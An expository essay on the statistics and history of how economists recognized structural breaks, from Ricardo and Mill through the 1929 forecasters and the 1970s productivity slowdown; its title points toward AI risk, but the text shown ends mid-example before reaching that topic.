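# Why expert communities recognize structural breaks late, and what that predicts for AI risk

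## What a structural break is and how fast it could be seen

A structural break is a lasting change in how an economy or other system behaves, as opposed to a passing fluctuation. For example, the average growth rate may shift, inflation may respond differently to unemployment, or the usual swings between boom and slump may become larger or smaller. Forecasters worry about breaks because almost every forecast assumes that the near future will resemble some stretch of the past, and after a break they may be using the wrong stretch.

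Experts have often accepted a structural break only years after it began. American productivity growth slowed in about 1973, but academic economists did not start to agree on this until the late 1970s. Such delays matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments rely on the same kinds of experts to tell them whether AI has changed growth, employment or the risk of catastrophe. But some breaks are hard for anyone to detect, so a long delay does not prove that experts overlooked clear evidence. It makes sense to ask first how fast a competent observer could have detected the break.

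If a country's labour productivity (output per hour worked) has grown by an average of 1.5% a year for a generation, and the average then rises to 2.5% and stays there, that is a structural break. It is a large one, because over 25 years the old rate would raise output per hour by 45% and the new rate would raise it by 85%. A single year of growth, however fast, is not a structural break, and this includes the rebound after a recession.

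Nobody observes the average directly. The statistical office publishes growth one year at a time, and figures such as 3.4% and then −0.2% would be unremarkable under the old average or the new one. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, put the typical yearly noise in American productivity growth at roughly one and a half percentage points, about the size of the breaks themselves. Quarterly figures are noisier. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, report that the annualized quarterly rate was above 5% or below zero 43% of the time between 1947 and 2006.

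### Three parts of the delay

The recognition lag is the time between a break, as dated in hindsight, and the point when most experts accept it. Part of it is a data lag, because statistical offices publish figures late and then revise them, sometimes by a lot. The official estimate of American productivity growth for 1996 was 0.7% in January 1997 and 2.5% two years later. Judging past experts therefore requires real-time data, the figures available when they formed their views. Another part is an inference lag, which even an unbiased observer faces because noisy data take time to show a change. The remaining delay is excess lag, and only that part needs an explanation in terms of habits, models or incentives.

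The best evidence on how data lag compares with inference lag comes from Goto, Jacobs and van Norden's *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (2025). They built a statistical model of American productivity that takes in successive releases of the official figures, and calculated how uncertain an efficient forecaster should be about a given year's trend as information arrives. They measure uncertainty as a variance, scaled here to 100 before any figure for that year exists. For labour productivity, knowing the model's parameters exactly reduces it to 97, the first official figure to 81, and the full run of revisions to 67. About a dozen further years of growth figures reduce it to 26. For total factor productivity (TFP), which measures efficiency and technology by comparing output with all inputs combined, the same steps give 92, 87, 78 and 36.

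Even perfect figures, available immediately, would leave at least two thirds of the uncertainty, so waiting for later data helps more than better statistics could. Goto and colleagues' real-time estimates detected shifts in the trend a few years late and sometimes showed false shifts around recessions.

Their model's estimates hardly change after five years, but real institutions sometimes revise theirs much later, which the model doesn't capture. The Congressional Budget Office, which does economic analysis for the US Congress, first estimated TFP growth for 2010 at 1.2% after removing the effects of the business cycle. It later lowered that estimate to 0.6%, then raised it to 3.0% in March 2021. The official figures for actual TFP growth in 2010 had stayed around 3.0% throughout, so the office had apparently changed its view of how much of that year's growth was a cyclical rebound. This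 doesn't show that the latest estimate is right, but neither late data nor noise explains a revision made eleven years later.

Excess lag is hard to measure because it is the delay left after subtracting the time a competent, unbiased observer would have needed to recognize the break. Competent observers can differ widely on how long that is, depending on what kinds of change they thought possible.

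### Finding a break in past data

Economists have formal tests for breaks. Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, is the simplest. The economist names a date, fits one equation to the whole record, then fits separate equations to the years before and after the date, and checks whether splitting the record reduces the errors by more than chance would. (The equation can be as plain as a single average.)

If an economist tests for a break in 1973 because growth visibly slowed after that year, the usual significance levels no longer apply, because the data have already been used to choose the date. Even when the date is chosen in advance, a significant result may come from a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

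Donald Andrews's 1993 test removes the need to name a date. The economist makes Chow's comparison at every candidate date and keeps the largest result. The largest of a hundred or more results will be fairly big even if nothing has changed, so the threshold for significance has to be higher. Hansen's lecture *Structural Breaks* (2012) applies the test to an equation for forecasting US output growth from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, well above the 1% significance threshold of 18.5 for a date fixed in advance, but only just above the 26.7 required when searching over dates. Hansen then used a simulation to allow for the small sample and for changes in the explanatory variables themselves. This raised the probability of so large a result by chance from 0.8% to 10.6%, leaving little evidence of a break.

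Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. In their procedure, the economist first tests whether there are any breaks. If the test finds any, the economist tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough. Each extra test adds a chance of finding a break that does not exist. For a search that allows up to five breaks, Boldea and Hall therefore recommend a 1% significance level at each step, which keeps the risk of a false detection across the whole procedure to about 5%.

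Economists in the 1970s had few of these tools. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed taking the largest statistic, but for about thirty years nobody knew how large it had to be to indicate a break. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for breaks at unknown dates, and methods for estimating those dates, among the major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

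The tools would have been of limited help to them, because the tests work well only with plenty of data on both sides of the break. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the record from the search. In a fifty-year record, this rules out the latest seven and a half years, which are the ones a forecaster cares about. Andrews later devised a separate test for the end of the record, which compares the latest few errors with those in earlier stretches of the same length, but a few observations can provide only so much information.

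Suppose growth rises by one point and the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With twenty years of data on each side of a known break date, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.47, so the rise is borderline at just over two standard errors. With twenty years before the break and only three after, the standard error is 0.93, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in four. If the date is unknown, the threshold for detecting a break rises from about two standard errors to about three.

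Real productivity data behave much like this. Edge and colleagues tested US nonfarm labour productivity for a single break, using data for 1948 to 2003. The result was significant only at about the 10% level, even though the data ended thirty years after the slowdown began. Growth had fallen and then recovered, and a test for one break works poorly when there are two that partly cancel.

### Learning about a drifting trend

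A forecaster cannot wait thirty years for a test. What most of them do, in effect, is to nudge an estimate of the trend whenever growth surprises them. Edge and colleagues wrote this down as a rule:

new trend estimate = old estimate + λ × (observed growth − old estimate)

The forecaster treats a share λ (lambda) of each year's surprise as news about the trend and the rest as noise. The main value of λ is 0.115 a year.

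If there is no noise in the earlier example, where a country's trend growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, observed growth is exactly 2.5% every year after the break. In the first year the forecaster is surprised by one full point and raises the estimate by 0.115 points, to about 1.62%. The second year's surprise and revision are slightly smaller, and the estimate rises to 1.72%. After n years the forecaster has recognized a share 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of the change, which is 46% after five years. It takes 5.7 years to recognize half of the change and about 19 to recognize 90%.

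| λ | Share recognized after 5 years | Years to recognize half | Years to recognize 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 34% | 8.3 | 28 |
| 0.115 | 46% | 5.7 | 19 |
| 0.22 | 71% | 2.8 | 9 |

These delays do not come from stubbornness. The rule is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something that one can observe only through noise, and it is the best possible rule if the trend really does drift by small random steps each year. How big λ should be then depends on one ratio, φ, the variance of the yearly steps in the trend divided by the variance of the yearly noise:

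λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

A λ of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the trend typically moves by less than 0.2 points in a year. A one-point jump in a year is then more than five standard deviations out, so the forecaster has all but ruled it out beforehand. When such a jump comes, the rule adjusts slowly because it treats the jump as a run of lucky years.

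The value of 0.115 is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Edge and colleagues took it from an earlier estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson, who had found about 0.03 a quarter for a similar model of total output. Estimates of this kind have very wide confidence bands. The 90% interval for one related estimate included zero, and a value of zero would mean the forecaster never learns anything. The estimates also use fully revised data. Real-time figures contain more error, so the right λ for someone using them is probably lower.

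But the rule describes actual economists well. Given real-time data, it closely tracked the published trend estimates of the 1990s and tracked those of the later 1970s reasonably well. A λ of about 0.10 best matched the professional forecasters of the 1990s and early 2000s. Measured against this rule, economists had almost no excess lag, since they learned about as fast as someone who believes in slow drift should. This comparison doesn't show whether they should have believed in slow drift.

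### A model with two growth states

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used a regime-switching model, which assumes that the trend stays in a high-growth or low-growth state for years at a time and occasionally switches, rather than drifting. The model uses the data to estimate the two growth rates and the chance of a switch, then calculates the probability that the economy is in the high-growth state in each quarter. Kahn and Rich estimated a recent version on data through the end of 2019, to exclude the large swings of the pandemic, and found growth rates of 1.3% and 3.0%.

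They also used more data series. In standard growth theory, output, real pay and consumption, each measured per hour worked, share one long-run trend because technical progress drives all three. Each series has its own noise, so a change that appears in all of them is more likely to be real. The model also uses hours worked to separate the business cycle from the trend.

Kahn and Rich tested the model on the figures available in August of each year. For the acceleration dated in hindsight to 1997, the probability of high growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data, and by 1999 it almost matched the estimate made with full hindsight. Their later paper for the Cleveland Fed, *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?*, reports a similar pattern for the 2005 slowdown, with the probability of low growth rising clearly in 2006 and nearing certainty by 2007. In both cases the model detected the shift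 within about two years, by which time an economist using the drift rule would have recognized 22% of it.

Some of this speed comes from the extra data and some from the assumption of two states. The effect of the assumption can be isolated with a hypothetical observer who sees only yearly productivity growth, with noise of 1.5 points, but knows that the average is always either 1.3% or 3.0% and switches about once in fifteen years. After a long spell of low growth, this observer puts the chance of the high state at 7%. If growth then runs at exactly 3.0%, that probability rises to 22% after one year, passes 50% in the third year and reaches 80% in the fifth. The forecaster who sees the same figures but assumes drift, with λ at 0.115, has recognized less than a third of the change by the third year and less than half by the fifth.

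The speed of recognition therefore depends on the kind of change an observer assumes is possible. A methodological prior is an assumption, built into a field's usual models, about what can change, how often and how fast. It can matter more than anything in the new data. An observer who assumes there are only two states learns fast because they only have to work out which one holds, but they can't recognize a third. If growth went to 6%, they would be sure of the high state almost immediately and keep forecasting 3.0%, while the slow rule's forecast would keep rising gradually.

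There are reasons to doubt the two-year figure. The model did not exist in 1997. Kahn and Rich (2003) published it in *Tracking the New Economy* when the acceleration was already several years old, and they chose a design with two growth states when they could already see that growth had been high, then low, then high again. A forecaster in 1996 would have had less reason to trust such a design. Kahn and Rich also found that productivity data alone, even corrected for the business cycle, did not establish the switch of the 1990s. They needed the data on pay and consumption as well.

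The slowdown of 2005 was also less clear at the time than it looks in retrospect. From the middle of that year, the model's probability of low growth rose, mainly because real pay was growing slowly. Then the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay growth upward, and the probability fell back. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the underlying trend was still strong. By the next year's data, the model had moved firmly to low growth, so it detected the break within about two years, despite the false signal from the data revision.

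A model with only two states can also be slow to detect a change. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) describes a model of the same family that uses TFP alone, with average growth of 2.0% in the high state and 0.6% in the low one. Its probability of low growth began to rise in the late 1960s but did not reach 90% until around 1980. The two growth rates are closer together than in the Kahn–Rich model, and the model has no second or third series to confirm a change.

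### Quick detection and false alarms

Raising λ from 0.115 to 0.22 cuts the time the forecaster takes to recognize half of a change from 5.7 years to 2.8, but it also makes the forecaster react about twice as strongly to noise. If the trend never changes and the yearly noise is 1.5 points, the estimate varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.37 points when λ is 0.115 and 0.53 points when it is 0.22. On the real-time data of the 1970s, the trend estimate with the higher λ fell from 2.8% to 1.3% between January 1974 and January 1975, then rose back to 1.9% by 1977.

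Sequential detection theory deals with this trade-off and grew out of factory inspection. An engineer measuring items as they come off a line wants to know soon when the machine has gone out of adjustment, without frequent false alarms that stop the line. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total, now known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM. To detect a possible rise in average growth from 1.5% to 2.5%, an analyst subtracts 2.0 (the midpoint) from each year's observed growth and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, and if it passes a set threshold, the analyst raises the alarm. While growth still averages 1.5%, the total loses half a point in a typical year and keeps returning to zero. Once the average has risen to 2.5%, the total gains half a point in a typical year and eventually passes the threshold.

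Everything depends on where the threshold is. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives roughly these results:

| Threshold (percentage points) | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 20 years | 5 years |
| 5.6 | 100 years | 10 years |
| 9.0 | 500 years | 17 years |

An observer who accepts one false alarm every twenty years can expect to detect the break in five years, but limiting false alarms to one a century extends the wait to ten. Larger breaks are quicker to detect. At one false alarm a century, a rise of 1.5 points takes about six years to detect and a rise of two points about four.

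In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no method can do much better than Page's in the worst case. The shortest possible worst-case delay is then approximately the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the information that each observation carries about the change. For a shift in an average, that information is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance of the noise. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms five times rarer adds some years to the delay but does not multiply it by five. A shift half as large takes up to four times as long to detect, since each observation carries only a quarter of the information.

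Even at one false alarm a century per series, false alarms add up because a profession watches many series at once. Twenty economists who each follow a different series to that standard will together produce a false alarm about every five years, if the series are independent. The Kahn–Rich model has had false alarms too, mostly around big economic turning points such as the recession of 2007 to 2009. How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how much harm a missed break does compared with a needless reaction, which cannot be determined statistically.

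More information per year shortens the delay without adding false alarms. A second series as good as productivity, with independent noise, would double the information and cut the ten-year delay in the table to between six and seven years. Kahn and Rich used pay and consumption for essentially this reason, but the gain in practice is smaller because, as they acknowledge, the same error can get into several series at once, for example through an inaccurate price index.

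## 1798 to 1945: industrial growth, the Depression and a false alarm

The Industrial Revolution was probably the largest structural break in modern economic history, yet the leading economists who lived through it expected growth to end. David Ricardo, John Stuart Mill and Thomas Malthus, who published his essay on population in 1798, all thought a growing economy was heading for a stationary state. In that state, population and capital stop growing because profits are too low to reward further investment.

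### Why growth had to end

Malthus supposed that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while farmers could at best add a fixed amount to the food supply in each period. After 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and only ten times as much food. Ricardo's *Principles* of 1817 explained how this pressure would bring investment to a halt.

Farmers use the best land first. To feed more people, they have to farm worse land or put more labour into the land they already farm, where each addition of labour yields less extra corn than the last. Suppose a worker grows ten sacks of corn a year on the best land, nine on the next grade and one fewer on each grade below, and that the worker's family needs six sacks to live. While there is enough of the best land, an employer pays the worker six sacks and keeps four. On second-grade land, the employer keeps only three. Employers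 then compete for the best land until its owner can charge one sack in rent, which leaves a profit of three there as well.

| Yield of the worst land in use | Wage | Profit per worker | Rent per worker on the best land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

In the last row nobody gains by investing more, so growth stops. Wages can rise above six sacks for a time, but Ricardo expected workers to respond by raising more children, whose competition for jobs would bring pay back down. Better farming methods raise every yield, and imported corn reduces the need for poor land, so both delay the end of growth. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* describes foreign trade as the only effective escape, which landlords obstructed by supporting Britain's tariffs on corn.

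The argument also applied to industry, since more woollen cloth required more sheep pasture and more iron required more woodland for charcoal. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian E. A. Wrigley calls such economies organic because nearly everything they made depended on what the land could grow in a year.

### Did they miss the Industrial Revolution?

Wrigley argues that Adam Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were unaware of the Industrial Revolution and all dismissed the possibility of one. He also thinks their reasoning was sound for every economy before theirs. It failed because coal could supply heat, and later power, that had previously come from fields and forests. Britain was already burning a lot of coal when Ricardo wrote, but his model contained only labour, capital and land, so coal could count only as another improvement that delayed the end of growth.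 The limit set by land was a methodological prior that had held for thousands of years.

But there was little growth for them to notice. No government measured national output, and historians' later estimates have changed a great deal. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per worker grew 1.3% a year from 1800 to 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's 1992 estimates imply only 0.38% a year from 1780 to 1830. Over fifty years, output per worker would nearly double at the first rate and rise by about a fifth at the second. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) uses newer data and finds a rise of 15.9% between 1770 and 1820.

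Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, date the acceleration in output per person to 1822, when trend growth rose from 0.27% to 1.03% a year. Smith had been dead for 32 years by then, and Ricardo died the following year. Growth in total output rose earlier, from 0.60% a year before 1781 to 2.04% after it, but population was also growing much faster. Ricardo's theory allowed for a long period in which output and population both grew.

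Even perfect statistics might not have persuaded a careful observer. Crafts and Mills estimate that growth in output per person had already sped up once, to 0.84% a year from 1663, and that the spurt had faded by 1707. Yearly growth was also noisy, with a variance at least 35 times that of the trend. When they fit a smoothly changing trend to the whole record, growth per person stays at least one standard error above zero only from 1830, and it never stays two above. They get much tighter estimates from straight trends with a few breaks, but they chose the break dates by eye from a historical account that nobody had in 1820, then checked that nearby dates fitted no better.

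Wages were a better clue. British population growth rose from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next fifty years. Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%, but real earnings rose by 11.6%. By the 1820s economists had wage and price records and censuses going back to 1801, so they could perhaps have noticed that wages had not fallen as expected. But two decades of war with France and several bad harvests would have made the comparison hard to trust.

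The charge fits Mill better. By the time he published his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1848, a quarter of a century of faster growth had raised output per person by about 30%, if the break came in 1822. Mill still held that the richest countries were always on the verge of the stationary state. He thought they had not reached it because "the goal itself flies before us", pushed back by inventions and the export of capital. Given that explanation, no amount of continued growth could show that the theory had failed. But whether Mill was late depends on when the break happened, which historians still dispute. Crafts and Mills report that an earlier test, by David Greasley and colleagues, put it in 1853, five years after Mill's book.

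Most of the delay was therefore data lag and inference lag. The classical model probably added some excess lag by Mill's time, though the amount could be anywhere from none to a few decades. Growth itself eventually changed minds, by continuing until a general rise in living standards was hard to dispute.

### Harvard and Yale in 1929

A century later American forecasters had monthly figures for prices, production, bank payments and interest rates. The Harvard Economic Service, which sold a weekly letter to businesses, summarized these in three curves, for speculation, business and money. In the cycles before the First World War, speculation had usually turned first, business next and interest rates last, and low interest rates had preceded the next recovery. The service's best-known rival was Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who built his own price indexes and made money central to his account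 of the business cycle.

In mid-October 1929, shortly before the stock market crashed, Fisher said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". In November the Harvard service told subscribers that a depression as serious as that of 1920–21 was outside the range of probability. In May 1930 it expected business to start recovering within weeks, and in November it expected the decline to end early in 1931. American output fell by more than 25% between 1929 and 1933 (David Andolfatto, *Alvin Hansen's Secular Stagnation*, 2016).

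Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro (1988), in *Forecasting the Depression*, concluded that Fisher and the Harvard service had both been systematically too optimistic, but that nothing in the data showed their optimism to be unwarranted. They examined whether anyone could have forecast the Depression, and how soon after the crash its severity should have been clear. To do this, they took the series that the two forecasters had assembled, added modern historical data, and applied statistical methods that did not exist in 1929. Their conclusion offers an alternative to wishful thinking, which is an obvious explanation because Fisher had put his own fortune into shares and the Harvard service had customers to keep.

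If that is right, the delay in 1930 was nearly all inference lag. The repeated downward revisions suggest under-reaction, but a single slump can't establish it. An unbiased forecaster would also revise downward repeatedly during a run of bad shocks, and some of the worst shocks, including the waves of bank failures that began in late 1930, came after the Harvard service's early forecasts.

This test is limited, because a statistical model that learns from past cycles will predict that the next one resembles them, as the forecasters did. A few decades of data without a great depression can't show that one is outside the range of probability. Dominguez and colleagues therefore make a good case that the Harvard and Yale forecasts were reasonable readings of the figures, but a weaker case that the forecasters' confidence was justified.

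### Alvin Hansen's stagnation thesis

By the end of the 1930s, many economists were ready to believe that the economy had changed permanently. In December 1938, Alvin Hansen of Harvard (not the Hansen of the break tests) gave the presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). He said that the western economies were going through a structural change as profound as the Industrial Revolution. He warned that economists who failed to explain it would contribute to "a dangerous lag in adjustments to change".

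He called the new condition secular stagnation ("secular" here means long-term), and described it as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which feed on themselves". He reasoned that people save part of their income at full employment, so businesses or governments have to invest enough to make up for the missing spending. If they don't, sales fall and workers lose their jobs. Investment in turn depends more on how fast demand is growing than on its level. A town of 1,000 houses that grows by 2% a year needs twenty new houses each year. If its growth slows to 1%, it needs ten, and half the builders have no work even though the town is still growing.

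Alvin Hansen traced the growth of investment to three sources: inventions, new territory and population. He thought the last two were running out. The American frontier had closed. Population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing by only half as much in the 1930s, and the best forecasts put the increase for the 1940s at a third of the 1920s figure. To gauge how slower population growth would affect investment, he reasoned that capital had grown about as fast as output before the First World War, and that more than half of American output growth had come from a larger labour force. He concluded that population growth had accounted for about 60% of capital formation in the United States in the late nineteenth century, and about 40% in western Europe. That left inventions, and he saw no new industry in the 1930s to match the railway or the car.

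He called the figures rough, said there was no basis for assuming that the era of great new industries had ended, and wanted technical progress to speed up. He also wanted public spending to prevent another collapse in national income, though he thought it should taper off before the economy reached full employment.

The thesis persuaded people partly because it explained why a strong recovery from 1933 to 1937 had given way to another recession, with unemployment still very high. It also fitted a familiar account of American history, in which the open frontier had driven the country's development. John Maynard Keynes and John Hicks took part in the same discussion as Hansen (O'Rourke, 2015, *Economic Impossibilities for our Grandchildren*). During the war, fear of a slump once military spending fell helped sustain the idea. Hansen's student Paul Samuelson and Everett Hagen argued in 1943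 that depressions would become more common, according to Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016, *Secular stagnation*).

The best-known attack on Hansen's thesis came in 1945, in a book by George Terborgh. Its publisher, a federation of machinery manufacturers, had an interest in the debate, but Terborgh made a good argument about timing. He pointed out that the rate of population growth had been falling, and the frontier closing, since before 1900, and no depression had followed. Hansen had looked instead at the number of people added each decade, which peaked in the 1920s. Terborgh added that slower population growth changes the age structure in a way that lowers saving, which leaves a smaller gap for investment to fill.

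The expected slump never came. By the usual estimates, unemployment had averaged about 19% in 1938, and it was below 4% in 1948. The population forecast was also wrong. The United States added 19 million people in the 1940s, instead of the forecast 5 million or so, and 28 million in the 1950s. The forecasters had mistaken the low birth rates of the Depression for a lasting change.

Hansen did not accept that the boom had refuted him. He argued in the 1950s that the federal government's much larger role had produced it, and that private investment alone would not have kept the economy at full employment. His critic William Fellner gave most of the credit to technical progress. Public spending, technology and population all grew together after the war, so the two explanations can't be fully separated. Hansen's claim was always conditional on policy, and he may have been partly right about policy's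 role. But the thesis was a false alarm in its claim that population growth and great new industries had faded for good.

Economists took a long time to drop the idea of secular stagnation. Backhouse and Boianovsky find that use of the phrase in economics journals kept rising until about 1950, when the boom was well under way. Hansen quickly became more optimistic after the war, but Samuelson remained cautious and gave the idea several pages in the first edition of his textbook in 1948. By the late 1950s it had fallen out of favour, and critics attributed the idea to economists' habit of treating any problem that lasts more than a short time as permanent. Samuelson's 1958 edition reduced it to a short paragraph, next to one on the opposite possibility of too much investment. The topic stayed in the textbook until 1985, and economists revived the phrase after 2013.

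## 1964 to 1982: the productivity slowdown and the Great Inflation

### The automation scare

In March 1964, when economists had largely stopped worrying about stagnation, a group of American writers, activists and academics told President Lyndon Johnson that automation had permanently changed the economy. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Robert Heilbroner, argued that computers and self-regulating machines had created "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. (The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.) The committee thought jobs could no longer distribute income, and wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income.

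The committee's evidence covered only a few years. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. By the committee's count, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts. The committee expected no significant growth in private employment in the coming years if automation spread to services. But three years of fast productivity growth after a recession are weak evidence of a new trend, and the updating rule would have raised an estimated trend of 3.2% by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

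That August, during what McGee's *Confronting Automation* calls an "automation panic", Congress set up a commission to study the question. Its fourteen members included union leaders and company executives but, by The New York Review of Books' count, only two economists. One was Robert Solow, a leading theorist of economic growth.

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that there had been no sharp break in technical progress and was unlikely to be one in the next decade. Growth in private output per hour had risen from 2% a year before 1945 to 3.2% since 1947, but more than half of that increase disappeared when the commission left out farming. It blamed unemployment on weak demand. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by 2.4% a year, 0.4 points less than was needed to keep unemployment from rising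 while both the labour force and output per hour grew.

Events soon supported the commission. Unemployment was about 5.0% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission and 3.8% when the commission reported (Conversable Economist, 2014). Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand, and private employers added roughly nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The automation scare was a false alarm, though it came mostly from outside the economics profession.

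But the commission was wrong about the next decade. It expected output per hour in the whole economy to keep growing at about 2.8% a year, and perhaps to accelerate moderately later. Instead, growth slowed around 1973, only seven years after the report.

### The breakdown of the Phillips curve

The commission's account of unemployment was standard economics. According to Gordon, Okun and Stein's *Postwar Macroeconomics* (1980), confidence in managing demand through taxes and public spending peaked in early 1966, just when the commission reported. If governments could reduce unemployment by raising demand, they needed to know how much inflation this would cause.

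In 1958 A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had historically risen faster when unemployment was low, and in 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow popularized a similar "Phillips curve" for American inflation. A government could apparently choose a point on the curve, such as 4% unemployment with 3% inflation, and stay there. Economists assumed that the curve itself would not move. Between 1961 and 1967 American unemployment fell from 7% to 3.8% while inflation rose from about 1% to about 3%, as a stable curve implied.

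Milton Friedman, in a lecture in December 1967, and Edmund Phelps, in papers of 1967 and 1968, predicted that the curve would move. They argued that workers and employers care about what wages will buy, so they add the inflation they expect to the pay they agree. A simplified version of their theory is:

inflation = expected inflation + (natural rate of unemployment − actual unemployment)

The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which inflation stays constant. Suppose it is 5%, people expect 2% inflation, and the government holds unemployment at 4%, which raises inflation to 3%. If people keep expecting 2%, inflation stays at 3%, and the government can keep unemployment at 4% indefinitely with only one extra point of inflation. But if people expect whatever inflation they saw the year before, inflation rises to 4% in the second year, 5% in the third, and so on for as long as unemployment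 stays below the natural rate.

Inflation had been low for years, so expectations had probably moved little, and the figures from 1961 to 1967 fitted both theories. Gordon and colleagues describe Friedman and Phelps as lone voices in 1966 and find little in 1967 prices to contradict the government's view. Economists who still trusted the curve then were not ignoring clear evidence.

The evidence came quickly. In 1968 inflation reached about 4.5%, although unemployment was similar to 1966, when inflation was only 3.2% to 3.5%. Many economists conceded that expectations mattered and that the curve was steeper in the long run, but still believed a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Unlike Mill's explanation for why the stationary state had not arrived, this revised theory could still be proved wrong, because it predicted that a recession would bring inflation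 down.

Unemployment rose from 3.6% at the end of 1969 to 5.9% a year later, but inflation fell only from 5.2% over 1969 to 5.0% over 1970. In the first half of 1971, with unemployment around 6%, inflation rose to an annual rate of 5.9%. President Richard Nixon froze wages and prices that August. According to Gordon and colleagues, statistical studies soon found no remaining basis for a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

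Robert Gordon recalls that he and his classmates began teaching in autumn 1967 and almost immediately found that their graduate training could not explain the economy. Even so, in 1971 he published a paper rejecting the theory of Friedman and Phelps. A year later he gave the theory equal prominence with the older view. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) traces the same shift through the journals and concludes that economists generally accepted the theory by the mid-1970s.

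The recognition lag was therefore at most about seven years from the prediction, and perhaps three or four from the first decisive data. It was probably short because inflation and unemployment rose together, which the old Phillips curve ruled out, and because economists could adopt a rival theory that had predicted the failure.

Policymakers who accepted the theory could still misjudge the natural rate of unemployment. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) reports that Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, and Herbert Stein, who served on Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, had both accepted the idea by the end of the 1960s. But Stein and his colleagues believed the rate was 4%, so they expected unemployment slightly above that to be enough to hold down inflation. Stein later called this the Council's most serious error under Nixon.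 Current estimates of the natural rate for the period are about 6%.

### The productivity slowdown

The Council also had to judge how fast the economy could grow. It published estimates of potential output, the amount the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. Potential output grows when the labour force grows or when each hour of work produces more, so it depends heavily on the productivity trend. These are the Council's estimates, as Edge and colleagues and Orphanides collected them:

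| Year of estimate | Trend growth in labour productivity | Growth in potential output |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 1974 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 1976 | none given | 3.75% |
| 1977 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 1979 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The 1970 figure for potential output looks high now, since actual output grew by an average of only 2.8% a year from 1970 to 1998. But the Council had assumed that growth would continue at about the rate of 1950 to 1969, the best two decades in the record, when output grew by 4.2% a year. Economists at the time also believed that potential growth had recently sped up a little.

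Whether the Council was slow to revise depends partly on when the slowdown began. In private business, growth in output per hour fell from 3.2% a year in 1957–67 to 2.1% in 1967–73. Orphanides dates the slowdown to the late 1960s. In 1980, Gordon and colleagues still attributed most of this early decline to the business cycle. Firms had been working near full capacity in 1967, which temporarily raised productivity, and by 1973 they had hired more people than they needed, as they tended to do late in a boom. The Council took about ten years to lower its estimate to 1.5% if the slowdown began in the late 1960s, or five or six years if it began in 1973.

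The recession of 1974–75 made the slowdown harder to recognize. Oil prices had soared, output fell, and for about two years nobody could easily tell a lower productivity trend from a bad slump. In 1976 the Council began a full review of its estimates, which led to the revision of January 1977. Even then the economist George Perry remained very optimistic about productivity. Academic economists started to agree that productivity growth had slowed only in the late 1970s, when Edward Denison and others published detailed studies of it.

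Little of the delay after 1973 looks like excess lag. By January 1979, the Council had recognized the full drop in productivity growth, from 2.8% to 1.5%. If that drop had happened all at once at the end of 1973, an estimate based on the updating rule would have reflected just under half of it by then. The comparison favors the Council, because the weak years before 1973 had already lowered its estimate.

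Economists accepted the slowdown without being able to explain it. Denison's 1979 study left most of it unexplained, and a year later Gordon and colleagues still called its causes a major puzzle. Economists were persuaded as years of weak productivity growth accumulated. This took longer than recognizing the collapse of the Phillips curve because no single year could rule out a return to the old trend.

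### How an overheated economy looked slack

A one-point error in a growth estimate builds up over time. The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, as a percentage of potential. A negative gap means workers and factories are idle, so demand can rise without much inflation. A positive gap means the economy is overheating.

Suppose actual and potential output both start at 100. Officials believe potential grows by 4.3% a year, as the Council did in 1970, but it really grows by 3%. Five years later, actual output is 118.

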